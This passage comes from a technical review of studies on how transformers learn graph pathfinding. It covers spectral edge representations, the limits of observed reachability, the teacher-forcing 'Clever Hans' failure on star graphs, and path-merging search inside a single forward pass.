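| Edge | 3–4 | 2–3 | 1–2 | 1–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 |
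|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.447 | 0.512 | 0.195 | −0.195 | −0.512 | −0.447 |

The goal, node 7, touches only the edge 6–7, whose coordinate is −0.447. From node 1, the edge 1–5 is 0.252 away from that edge and the edge 1–2 is 0.642 away, so the algorithm moves to node 5. The edge 5–6 is only 0.065 away, so it moves to node 6, then takes the edge 6–7, at distance zero, to the goal. The coordinates do not follow the chain exactly (2–3 lies further out than 3–4), which is one reason to regard the method as approximate.

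The attention heads described earlier, which look at edges touching the current node and edges touching the goal, would supply the two groups. Cohen and colleagues also compared the vectors at the edge markers after the first layer with the spectral coordinates. For the model with four heads, distances between pairs of edges measured with the vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with those measured with the coordinates. When they ran the algorithm by itself on the test set, it found the shortest path in 99.32% of cases.

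The models' behaviour fits a distance rule in other ways. They first learned to connect nodes that share an edge, then improved on longer paths of all lengths together. Path length did not reliably predict difficulty, although one would expect longer paths to be harder if the models followed them edge by edge. Most failures occurred on graphs with many paths only slightly longer than the shortest one, where small errors in distance matter most.

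Cohen and colleagues also predicted that, to represent the whole Laplacian, a model's width must exceed the number of edges, which can be as high as 45. Models with a width of 64 or more learned the task, and one with a width of 32 did not. The narrow model could learn from graphs with at most 25 edges but failed at 35. These results agree with the prediction, though any method that needs a separate direction for each edge would have the same limit.

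The spectral account seems less certain than the backward-chaining one. No experiment changed an edge's vector to see whether the model would choose a different node. The correlation uses distances averaged over 100 reorderings and renamings of each graph, but the model must choose from a single ordering, in which the causal mask hides later edges from earlier ones. The algorithm's accuracy may also be overstated, because the researchers seem to have picked the number of eigenvectors that worked for each graph. One was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and they used more for the rest. It is also unclear how a single layer would calculate the coordinates.

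### A record of which nodes lead to which goals

*ALPINE* returns to the setting of Khona and colleagues, in which the network learns one fixed graph from example paths. It starts from an ideal procedure that uses two tables. The adjacency table contains a 1 for every edge $i\to k$. The reachability table contains a 1 wherever a path leads from $k$ to the goal $t$. At each step, the procedure picks any node that has a 1 in both the current node's row of the adjacency table and the goal's row of the reachability table.

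A one-layer, single-head transformer can store both tables if its width is about the number of nodes. In the paper's construction, the feed-forward part holds the adjacency table and the attention values hold the reachability table. Attention always goes to the goal, and the network adds the two rows together. To see what training produces, the paper simplifies the network further, until the probability of writing $k$ at node $i$ with goal $j$ is

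$$\hat p(k\mid i,j)=\frac{\exp\big(W^M_{ik}+W^V_{jk}\big)}{\sum_\ell\exp\big(W^M_{i\ell}+W^V_{j\ell}\big)}.$$

This is again a sum of one term for the current node and one for the goal. Each pair of nodes now has its own entry, whereas Khona and colleagues' network has inner products between shared vectors.

Training changes the entry for goal $j$ and node $k$ according to the gradient of the loss $\ell$,

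$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^V_{jk}}=\sum_i N_{ij}\,\hat p(k\mid i,j)-\sum_i N_{ijk}.$$

$N_{ij}$ is the number of times the training data have $i$ as the current node and $j$ as the goal, and $N_{ijk}$ is the number of those times when $k$ came next. The gradient is therefore the expected number of times $k$ appears on the way to $j$ under the network's predictions, minus the actual number. If other nodes appeared on the way to $j$ but $k$ never did, the gradient is always positive. Training then keeps lowering the entry, whether $k$ has no path to $j$ or has one that is missing from the training data.

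As a result, the network learns only what the paper calls observed reachability. A node counts as leading to a goal only if it appeared after the start on some training path to that goal. Suppose the training paths for graph A are 1, 2, 3, 4, then 1, 5, 6, and then 6, 7. Together they contain every edge. When the network has to find a path from 1 to 7, the idealised scores are:

| Possible next node | Edge from 1 | Observed on the way to 7 | Total |
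|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 4 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct node, 5, ties with the node on the wrong arm and with the goal, which cannot be reached in one step. The adjacency table contains the edges 5→6 and 6→7, but the network has no step that joins them.

Trained networks showed the same weakness. Pairs that were reachable but not observed had almost the same average weight as pairs with no path. Accuracy was usually much lower when the network had to join pieces of several training paths, even with six layers and six heads. Performance depended more on the width of the vectors. At width 120, accuracy tended to fall as the graph grew from 100 to 500 nodes, while extra layers helped only slightly and extra heads hardly helped. The paper reports consistent results on Blocksworld, a planning benchmark about stacking blocks.

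*ALPINE* attributes the failure to the training objective. Training loss is lowest when the predictions match the frequencies in the data, $N_{ijk}/N_{ij}$, so moving probability to unobserved routes would raise it. This argument applies only to combinations of current node and goal that occur in training. For new combinations the loss imposes no penalty, and the outcome depends on how the network generalises.

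### Can stored vectors do better than a record?

Khona and colleagues' network adds up the same two kinds of information but succeeds on almost all new pairs. The choice of test pairs may explain part of the difference. Even when a pair is new, the training data may already contain the reachability information the network needs, because other paths to the same goal passed through one of the start node's children. This probably happens often, since the training data includes all the paths between a fifth of the pairs.

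One of their experiments is harder to explain that way. They trained two-layer networks on layered graphs with paths below a certain length, and tested them on pairs of nodes at least that far apart. No training path could have shown the right next node toward such a goal. Networks that wrote out a path were still more accurate than networks that answered directly at judging whether a path existed, and their advantage was larger when the training paths were shorter. Khona and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks combine parts of different training paths. But in this experiment the researchers scored only the final yes-or-no token, not every edge of the written path, so the result doesn't directly contradict *ALPINE*.

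Shared vectors could also affect how well a network does on new pairs. With a separate entry for each pair, what the network learns about one pair stays with that pair. Vectors of a few dozen numbers can't keep 200 nodes fully separate, so an update for one pair changes the scores of others. In Khona and colleagues' one-layer networks, about 20 dimensions were enough for a graph of 200 nodes, and success on new pairs appeared fairly abruptly around that number of dimensions. However, having fewer dimensions than nodes is not enough by itself, because *ALPINE*'s networks also had fewer on the larger graphs and still did badly on pairs that required joining paths.

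Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, studied how a graph's shape affects whether transformers can learn its connectivity. Their four-layer networks receive two nodes from a memorised graph and answer whether the second is reachable from the first, without writing a path. Roy and Saparov expected this to be easier if a few coordinates per node could encode the answer. In what they call a $k$-dimensional grid graph, every node has $k$ coordinates, and $v$ is reachable from $u$ exactly when none of $v$'s coordinates is smaller than the corresponding coordinate of $u$. A network that has learned the coordinates can therefore answer by subtracting $u$'s from $v$'s and checking that no difference is negative.

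The networks learned connectivity on grids with few dimensions. More dimensions made the task harder, and larger models generalised better. Graphs made of many separate chains were difficult, and for these a larger graph helped more than a larger model.

Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains do not fit as easily into a few dimensions, but the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because two are enough for any number of chains. For example, the chain A→B→C can have the coordinates (1,4), (2,5), (3,6), and the chain D→E→F can have (4,1), (5,2), (6,3). Both coordinates increase along each chain, and any move from one chain to the other decreases one of them. One dimension is too few even for these two chains. Training may not find the two-dimensional arrangement.

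Without the start, the arms of a star graph are also separate chains, and they are the worst case for a record of observed reachability. Only the start has an edge to a leading node, so the record can connect a leading node with the far end of its arm only if training has already shown the full path from the start to that end. Noroozizadeh and colleagues (2025) returned to the star graph with memorised edges, and the title of their paper, *Deep Sequence Models Tend to Memorize Geometrically*, suggests another possibility. If the nodes of an arm had similar vectors, a model could use the goal's vector to find the right leading node even if no training path had connected the two.

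### Searching or reading off an answer

A model searches if it follows edges one after another while processing the prompt, with each step depending on the result of the last. It could instead compare candidates by a quantity that is already available.

| Study | Where the graph is | What decides the next node | What limits the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | In the prompt | The route traced back from the goal | Number of layers |
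| Cohen and colleagues | In the prompt | Probably distances between edge vectors | Width relative to the number of edges |
| Khona and colleagues | In the weights | Inner products with the goal and current node | Width and choice of training paths |
| *ALPINE* | In the weights | Stored edges plus observed reachability | Which routes training has shown |

By this definition, the tree model searches, at least for goals up to five edges away. In the scrubbing test, the intermediate nodes appear in the expected order, one layer after another. The one-layer networks of Khona and colleagues and of *ALPINE* look up a stored quantity and have no second layer to continue from the first layer's result. The program that generated the training paths did the searching, and the networks store a summary of those paths.

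The shortest-path models fall in between. Their weights can't contain distances for graphs they have never seen, so they must compute something from each prompt. If the spectral account is right, they place all the edges at once and then compare distances, without following a route node by node. That would explain how two layers can handle paths of ten nodes.

It is hard to say why one network learned to search and another to measure distance, since the tree model also had more layers, graphs without loops, and tokens that distinguished sources from targets. Cohen and colleagues regard the connection between depth and algorithm as an open question, and training models of different depths on the same graphs would test this directly. All these path-writing networks learned to use the goal through ordinary next-token training on correct paths, so that kind of training alone can't explain why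 similar models fail on star graphs given in the prompt.

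## March 2024: how teacher forcing rewards following edges instead of planning

In March 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan reported that networks trained in the ordinary way on star graphs choose the leading node at random, even when the test graphs have the same shape as the training graphs. They attribute this to teacher forcing, which supplies so much of the correct route during training that a network can predict most nodes without using the goal. The one node that depends on the goal is then too hard to learn by itself.

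### Errors in generation and errors in learning

Arguments about whether next-token prediction can produce plans often start from the chain rule of probability,

$$P(r\mid p)=\prod_i P(r_i\mid p,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}),$$

which holds for any answer $r$ to any prompt $p$. A network that got every factor right would produce perfect plans, one token at a time. The usual reply is that small errors add up. If each token has a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, an answer of $L$ tokens is right with a probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^L$.

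Bachmann and Nagarajan think both arguments leave out a more basic problem. The formula describes how errors accumulate during generation, and it assumes that training has already made $\epsilon$ small at every step. They argue that on some tasks, training fails to do this.

Two hypothetical networks write routes in a star graph with five arms. The first picks the leading node at random and then follows edges without a mistake. It finds 20% of the routes, whether the arms have 5 nodes or 200. The second picks each node correctly with 99% probability, so it finds 96% of the routes on 5-node arms and about 14% on 200-node arms. A program that catches mistakes and backs up could recover most of the second network's routes, because the right move is nearly always the one the network rates most likely. The first network goes wrong at the first step, where its predictions contain no information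 about the goal.

### What edge look-up leaves to learn

In graph A, with start 1 and goal 7, the answer is 1, 5, 6, 7. Suppose the network has learned only edge look-up. The loss for each token is $-\ln$ of the probability the network gives the correct node.

| Node to predict | Correct nodes supplied | Matching edges | Probability of the correct node | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1→2 and 1→5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
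| 6 | 1, 5 | 5→6 | about 1 | about 0 |
| 7 | 1, 5, 6 | 6→7 | about 1 | about 0 |

Training changes the weights in proportion to the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. That gap has closed for nodes 6 and 7, so only the prediction of the leading node still changes the weights much. On arms of 20 nodes, 18 of the 19 predictions after the start hardly affect the weights for the same reason.

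Those nodes could have helped the network learn to find the leading node. To predict 6 from the prompt alone, it would have to find the edge that ends at 7 and read off its source. To predict 5, it would have to go back one more edge. Each earlier node adds another step, up to the leading node. With teacher forcing, the network can instead look up each of those nodes separately, without using the goal.

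Bachmann and Nagarajan expect networks to learn the look-ups first, since an induction head can do them. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, which discusses the same failure, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) explain that networks tend to learn simple rules early in training, which leaves little gradient for learning more complex ones.

"Clever Hans" was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching its trainer and responding to involuntary cues. Without the trainer, its answers were wrong. In the star graph, the cues are the correct earlier nodes, which the network receives throughout training but not when it has to write the route itself.

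Most known shortcuts in language models connect the question to the answer, such as guessing the first digits of a product from the first digits of the factors. They usually cause errors when the test questions differ from the training questions, such as when the numbers are longer. The Clever Hans shortcut connects one part of the answer to another, so it can fail even on questions like those in training. More training data doesn't remove it, because edge look-up predicts the later nodes of every star graph correctly.

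### Why the leading node is hard to learn by itself

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) describes how a network has to trace the goal's arm backwards to write the leading node. Tracing it takes two steps in graph A and $M-2$ steps on an arm of $M$ nodes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan treat learning as a search for the right program. Each step of the program is a subroutine that the network has to pick from a set $C$ of candidates. One candidate might find the current node in the edge list and return the token one position before it, another might return the token two positions before it, and so on. Only one candidate moves from an edge's target to its source. If the program has $l$ steps, there are $|C|^l$ possible programs.

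The loss on the leading node gives no partial credit. Suppose a program for graph A correctly steps from 7 to 6 but then returns 3 instead of 5. Its answer is as wrong as if both steps were bad, so getting the first step right does not lower the loss.

With 10 candidates per step, an arm of 5 nodes allows $10^3$ programs, and an arm of 20 nodes allows $10^{18}$. If the network received feedback after every step, it could settle the steps one at a time, and the 20-node arm would take at most 180 trials.

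The paper's Proposition 3 generalises this. Its conditions are that the task requires composing $l$ subroutines from $C$, and that changing any one of them completely changes the first $k$ tokens of the answer. Learning from those $k$ tokens alone then takes time $\Omega(|C|^l)$, or at least in proportion to the number of programs. Bachmann and Nagarajan list several situations in which this doesn't hold:

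- The network has seen the task before with its steps written out, or it is biased towards using the same subroutine at every step. In the second case it has only $|C|$ programs to try.
- The arms are very short. With three nodes per arm, the leading node is simply the node before the goal.
- The task has a parallel solution that doesn't go through the steps in sequence.
- The graph is so small, relative to the training data, that the network can memorise its way to an answer.

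The last exception applies to one of the graphs in the paper's own experiments. A star graph with two arms of five nodes has eight edges, which can appear in $8!=40{,}320$ orders. For each order, a network could learn the leading node's position in the prompt, which doesn't depend on the node names. The 200,000 training graphs included about five for each order, yet the networks failed, so training does not necessarily find such a solution even when the data would allow it.

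The proposition is an informal argument, and Bachmann and Nagarajan say they have not formally proved their claims. Gradient descent also doesn't try out finished programs one by one. A partly learned look-up may already slightly raise the probability of the right node, which training could build on. For short arms the count isn't very large, so the evidence there comes mainly from the experiments.

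The argument suggests why the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues could learn from ordinary training. A binary tree can have forks all along the route, so looking up edges leaves several choices open. At a fork directly above the goal, the network only has to recognise the goal among the children. One level higher, it has to work back one step from the goal. These easy cases may prepare the network for harder ones, whereas a star graph with long arms has no such easy cases. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) introduced a binary-tree task for a related reason, which is that the supplied nodes do not determine the next one.

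### Chance-level accuracy on familiar graphs

For each experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training graphs with the same number and length of arms. They drew the node labels from 100 numbers, shuffled the edges, and put the goal at the end of a random arm. The test graphs had the same shape but different labels, so the networks did not have to generalize to longer arms or more of them.

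The researchers tested three networks. GPT-Mini is a transformer with 12 layers and vectors of width 384, trained from scratch. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers and a width of 1,280, and was already trained on ordinary text. Mamba, also trained from scratch, processes a sequence recurrently instead of by attention. They included it to test whether the problem was specific to transformers. They trained the smaller models for up to 500 passes through the data, because some networks start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data.

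The table gives GPT-2 Large's results as percentages of test graphs. The "leading node only" column is the accuracy on that node, and the other three results are for complete paths.

| Star graph | Random choice | Ordinary training | Leading node only | Path reversed | Correct prefix hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
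| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

After ordinary training, GPT-Mini and Mamba were also within two percentage points of random choice on graphs with up to ten arms. Both fitted the training answers perfectly, which they couldn't have done by looking up edges and guessing. Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain that a network memorises the leading node for each training graph. That doesn't help on a new graph, so the network picks any child of the start and follows the edges from there.

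To test for the shortcut directly, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct leading node with a random child of the start and let the network continue. In graph A, this could mean supplying 1, 2 when the goal is 7. On graphs with up to ten arms, all three networks followed the supplied arm to its end in about 96% to 100% of cases. They even wrote the wrong arm's last node, although every training answer ended with the goal and they could have learned to copy it from the prompt.

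Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no program wrapped around such a network could extract a plan from it. On a star graph, however, a program could supply the first node of each arm in turn and keep the arm that ends at the goal. The program would then do the search that the network has not learned, much as a written search trace does.

The results differ on the graphs with 20 arms, where all three networks struggled even to fit the training data and none followed a supplied arm to the end. GPT-Mini and Mamba found no correct paths, which is worse than guessing and provides little evidence about planning. GPT-2 Large's figures are also hard to reconcile, because it could not have found 3.5% of the paths without following some arms to the end.

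Accumulating errors caused almost none of the failures. When given the correct leading node on graphs with two arms, GPT-Mini nearly always completed the route, even with a path length of 40.

### The leading node without the shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested whether the leading node is easy to learn without the shortcut, which might interfere by, for example, drawing the weights into a region from which training can't escape. They removed the rest of the path from the answer, so that GPT-2 Large had only the leading node to predict. It still did no better than chance. The shortcut therefore does its damage indirectly, by reducing the task to a problem that the network can't learn anyway.

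Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, obtained the same pattern with a six-layer transformer and ten times as many training graphs. The edges also appeared in a new order on every pass, to discourage memorisation. Frydenlund trained 11 networks for each condition and each number of arms from two to five. None learned to write the path forwards, none learned the leading node by itself, and all of them learned to write the path in reverse. (Frydenlund also found modified versions of the task that ordinary training can solve, which raises the question of how far the shortcut is really to blame.)

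The failure still appears in newer work. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a network trained by next-token prediction on graphs with five arms fitted its training data, but its test accuracy stayed at one in five.

The failure does depend on the graph being in the prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues had networks memorise the edges of a single star graph with up to 10,000 arms, and trained them to write the full path for three quarters of the arms. Accuracy on the remaining arms was as high as 100%. A network trained only on the leading node also did far better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the node vectors the network learns, which reflect distances across the whole graph. Comparing vectors takes one step however long the arm is, so the network has no chain of subroutines to discover, and the argument about $|C|^l$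 programs no longer applies.

### Writing the path in reverse

For graph A, the reversed answer is 7, 6, 5, 1. The network copies the goal from the prompt and then only has to look up each edge in reverse, with no forks along the way.

All three networks learned this, with at least 96% of paths correct on graphs with up to ten arms. GPT-2 Large also learned it with 20 arms. The prompt must therefore contain enough information to find the route, and 200,000 graphs are enough to learn the look-up. Teacher forcing is not always harmful, since the reversed networks were trained with it too. For them, predicting each node from the one before it is also the right way to solve the problem.

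Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that these networks can both represent and learn the route back from the goal. Their experiment shows this only for one step at a time, because a network that writes the route in reverse can read each step from its own output before taking the next. A network that writes the route forwards has to take all those steps in a single forward pass, and success in reverse doesn't show that training could ever produce a network that does this.

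### Hiding the correct prefix

The other intervention keeps the path in its normal order but takes away the cues. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced every correct node in the input with the same dummy token $m$, while the nodes to be predicted stayed the same. Training then increases

$$\sum_i \log P(r_i\mid p,\underbrace{m,\dots,m}_{i-1}).$$

They call this teacherless training and took it from earlier work on faster text generation. The dummy tokens stay in place during testing, so the network can't read its own earlier choices either.

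This task is hard because the network must work out the whole route back from the goal, keeping the intermediate nodes in its internal vectors, before it predicts the leading node.

In most cases the networks could not even fit the training data. Mamba failed on every graph, and GPT-Mini learned only the smallest. GPT-2 Large succeeded on four of six shapes, including the one with two arms of ten nodes (98.8%), which is not in the table. It is unclear whether GPT-2 Large did better because of its size or its earlier training on text.

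The successes are still the best evidence about the cause. On graphs with ten arms, the same network went from 10.3% to 97.8% when the correct prefix was removed. A transformer can therefore compute the leading node in one forward pass, and training can find weights that do it. On graphs with five arms of five nodes, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes closer to the goal first and the leading node last. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed the same order, which would be expected if learning each node helps the network learn the one before it in the path.

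Training on the leading node alone also removes the shortcut, but it fails. Predicting the other nodes without help seems to matter because it leads the network step by step to the hard one. Later work on multi-token prediction pursues the same idea by training networks to predict several future nodes at once.

### From star graphs to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends well beyond graphs. One example is a story in which two friends, Alex and Bob, want to defeat an evil king. Bob turns on Alex, loses the fight, and reveals that he was a double agent who failed on purpose. Alex then uses Bob's information to defeat the king. The story's author must have known that Bob was a double agent before writing the betrayal.

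Under teacher forcing, a network predicts the explanation after reading about the betrayal and the confession, so it can fit the explanation to those events without learning that the writer chose them to set it up. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a network would learn to write arbitrary twists and then improvise reasons for them, however many stories it trained on. They present this as speculation that would be hard to test, and leave open whether the failure affects ordinary text generation.

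The comparison is imperfect because partial progress usually helps with the opening of a story but not with a star graph. In a star graph, every child of the start looks equally likely until the network has traced the whole route. But a network that has learned a little about double agents can predict some details of Bob's behaviour slightly better, which lowers the loss.

When a network writes a sum from left to right, the first digit depends on carries from digits that come later. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that GPT-Mini learned three-digit addition from fewer examples than ordinary training required when it wrote the digits in reverse. Hiding the correct prefix was almost as efficient as reversing the digits. According to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), networks that write the most significant digit first do come to represent the carries they need, although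 the loss at each position covers only the current digit. A carry depends on columns beyond the next one only when the two digits in the next column add up to 9, which happens in one case out of ten, so a network that uses only the next column is right most of the time.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the conjecture, using small artificial tasks with many correct answers. In one, the network memorises a graph of parents and children, then has to produce new triples of two siblings followed by their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first, although it comes last in the answer. But under teacher forcing, the network can identify the parent from the two siblings already supplied, without planning. It must then learn which children are siblings pair by pair. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, that takes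 on the order of 250,000 examples instead of 5,000.

The researchers scored the networks by the share of their answers that were correct, new and different from one another. Teacherless training raised this score nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks for a language model with 2 billion parameters. Small transformers gained much less, or nothing. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ordinary training on these tasks as mediocre and needing a lot of data, whereas on the star graph it fails completely. They also tried the method on news summaries, which are a more realistic but less open-ended test. On one dataset, it made the summaries from larger versions of GPT-2 slightly more varied without changing their quality. On the other, the difference was not always noticeable.

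## December 2024: search inside one forward pass

A path-only answer for a star graph consists of one hard choice followed by easy edge look-ups. In December 2024, Kim, He and colleagues trained models on the hard choice alone. Given an edge list, a start and a goal, their models output only the next node on a path to the goal. Because the answer has no earlier nodes to continue from, a model can't use the Clever Hans shortcut and has to do the whole search in one forward pass.

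Small transformers learned to search graphs in one forward pass almost perfectly when the training graphs required enough long searches and had no patterns that made searching unnecessary. But fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and larger models were not clearly better at learning the task.

### How far a model has to look

Kim, He and colleagues rate each problem by its lookahead, the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. The shorter length counts because a model can identify the right branch either by following it to the goal or by following every wrong branch to its end.

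The simplest of the paper's three graph generators, which the researchers call naive, places up to 41 nodes in a row. It gives each node between one and four parents from among the nodes to its left, most often one. Then it shuffles the names and picks a start and a goal at random. It can in principle produce any graph without loops in which no node has more than four incoming edges, but the chance of a graph falls exponentially with its lookahead, and a lookahead above 6 is extremely unlikely.

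The star generator produces graphs like those of Bachmann and Nagarajan, but the number and length of the arms vary from one graph to the next. The balanced generator makes every lookahead equally common:

1. It picks a lookahead $L$ and builds a chain of $L$ edges from the start to the goal.
2. It attaches one or more other chains to the start, each with $L$ or $L+1$ edges.
3. It adds a chain of random length, possibly zero, that leads into the start.
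4. It adds more nodes, each with up to three parents and up to three children among the existing nodes. Nodes that already have many edges are more likely to receive new ones.
5. It shuffles the names.

After step 2, no wrong branch ends early, so a model has to look $L$ edges ahead. But the graph is still a star, in which the start has no incoming edge and every other node has exactly one. A model could rely on this, for instance by tracing back from the goal with a method that can't handle forks. Steps 3 and 4 remove these regularities. Because step 4 favors well-connected nodes, a few nodes end up with many edges, which rules out methods that work only when every node has few. With 41 nodes, the largest lookahead is 20, since the start and two chains of 20 edges use up all the nodes.

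### What each kind of training produced

The researchers trained a separate six-layer model for each generator, using 883 million examples per model, and a fourth model on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new graphs. The last six columns show results on balanced graphs with the given lookahead.

| Training graphs | Naive | Star | 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
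|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The naively trained model answered 99% of naive graphs correctly, so testing it only on graphs from the same generator would have hidden its weakness. Its accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of 5, even though some of its training graphs had lookaheads that large. Accuracy rose to about 50% at longer lookaheads, probably because guessing becomes more successful as the branches get longer. A graph of 41 nodes has room for eight branches of 5 edges but only two of 20.

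Training on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 gave 99% accuracy at a lookahead of 13 and 96% at 14. Accuracy fell to 84% at 15 and to about half from 17 onwards.

The star-trained model's perfect score on star graphs is surprising because, in 2024, neither Bachmann and Nagarajan nor Frydenlund could train a network to predict the leading node by itself. Kim, He and colleagues trained their model without a causal mask, on hundreds of times as many graphs, and on short arms as well as long ones. They did not test which of these differences mattered.

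Some evidence suggests that easy examples help. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025), a transformer had to apply several functions from its prompt one after another. It failed to learn the task from four-function examples alone, but learned it from a mixture of examples with one, two and four functions. The short examples may give a network credit for learning part of the task, which star graphs with long arms do not.

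### Path-merging

Kim, He and colleagues propose that their models search from every node at once. At each node's position, the network keeps a set of nodes reachable from there. In every layer, it uses attention to find a node at the edge of this set and adds that node's set to it. Both sets have grown in earlier layers, so each layer can double the distance covered.

Take a chain of eight edges, 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9. The network has to establish that 9 is reachable from 1. In the ideal case, the set at node 1 grows as follows:

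| Layer | What the layer adds at node 1 | Set at node 1 afterwards | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Node 2, from the edge 1→2 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | The set at node 2, which is 2, 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 3 | The set at node 3, which is 3, 4, 5 | 1 to 5 | 4 |
| 4 | The set at node 5, which is 5 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 8 |

Layer 4 can add four edges at once because layers 1 to 3 have already computed, at node 5, which nodes come after it. In this scheme, $\ell$ layers cover a distance of $2^{\ell-1}$ edges. The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues, which climbs from the goal one edge per layer, would need nine layers for the same chain.

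Each node's set can also contain the nodes that lead to it. In graph A, the set at the goal 7 would then grow from {6, 7} to {5, 6, 7}. This set includes 5 and will never include 2, so the correct choice at the start is 5.

The researchers counted merges along the correct path in 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9 to see which direction the trained models use. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, each node copied mainly from the node one step before it in layers 1 and 2, two steps before it in layer 3, and four steps before it in layer 4. These are the distances in the table, in reverse. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, layers 1 and 4 mostly ran backwards and layers 2 and 3 mostly forwards. Kim, He and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on a model's random starting weights, but two models with different training data are too few to tell.

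### Reconstructing the computation

The evidence for path-merging comes from a procedure that takes one example at a time and works out which attention weights matter and why:

1. Run the model normally and record its attention weights and its answer.
2. In the last layer, change each attention weight at the final position, first to zero and then to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the score of the model's answer by more than a threshold, mark that weight as important. (Raising a weight is a necessary test because some heads attend to every token except one, and the exception carries the information.)
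3. Do the same in the earlier layers. A weight there is important if changing it affects the answer or an important weight in the last layer.
4. Find out what each important weight depends on. Replace one node's name throughout the prompt with an unused name, or blank out one position, and see whether the match between query and key changes. This shows what information the two vectors contain and use.
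5. Build up from the first layer, keeping only those operations whose inputs the earlier steps can account for and which lead to the answer.

The researchers then look for merges among the remaining operations. They count an example as explained by path-merging if an unbroken series of merges carries every node on the correct path from the first layer to the final position.

By this criterion, path-merging explained 92% to 99% of examples for the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, with 100 examples per lookahead. For an untrained model, it explained 5% of examples on the easiest graphs and none on the others, so the procedure does not find merges everywhere.

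Finding path-merging in a high share of graphs does not guarantee correct answers. The procedure found it in 88% of graphs with a lookahead of 5, but the naively trained model got only 26% of those graphs right. A network can evidently merge the whole correct path and still choose the wrong node, so the criterion shows that merging takes place, but not that merging alone produces the answer. The procedure also discards operations that don't fit the account, and Kim, He and colleagues accept that the models may use other methods alongside path-merging.

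The models rarely merge as efficiently as in the table above. The researchers call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. If node 1 has the set {1, 2} and could copy {2, 3} from node 2, copying only {2} would not be maximal. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, between 69% and 86% of merges were maximal, depending on the test graphs.

Training does not require the models to do better, because six layers of perfect doubling would cover 32 edges and no training graph requires more than 20. This may also explain why models trained on lookaheads up to 12 did not generalize far beyond that. A model that always doubled would go from covering 8 edges to covering 16, so it could handle lookaheads of 15 and 16 without having seen them, whereas the range of a model that merges less fully can end anywhere past 12.

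The procedure also takes a lot of compute. A six-layer model computes about 98,000 attention weights for a 128-token input, and the number grows with the square of the input length, so the researchers could apply the procedure only to small models.

### Larger graphs and larger models

In the first size experiment, Kim, He and colleagues kept the models at eight layers and a width of 16 and raised the maximum graph size from 9 to 49 nodes. They trained 14 models for each size, with different random seeds, and counted a run as converged if it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training graphs. The share of runs that had converged after 236 million examples fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Even the best converged runs had higher test losses on larger graphs.

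Eight layers of doubling could in principle cover 128 edges, so depth does not explain the limit. Some of the failed runs may have needed more training, since the six-layer model learned graphs of up to 41 nodes almost perfectly with 883 million examples, nearly four times as many. The experiment therefore does not show that such models can never learn the larger graphs.

The second experiment kept the graphs at a maximum of 31 nodes and widened the models from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, with four seeds for each size. Training typically stalls at a loss of about 1 before the model finds the solution. Larger models reached this plateau with fewer examples, but there was no clear relation between a model's size and how much training it needed to solve the task. Results varied widely between seeds, so four per size could be too few to reveal a modest advantage for larger models.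 The researchers don't rule out that much larger models would learn to search.

Most language models have a causal mask, unlike the main models here. The researchers therefore repeated both experiments with decoder-only models, which do have one, and with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding token positions. These models had the same difficulty with larger graphs, and extra parameters again did not help. A version in ordinary words, with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" in place of edges, also became harder to learn as the graphs grew. (The paper's experiments with written search steps ran into trouble on larger graphs too.)

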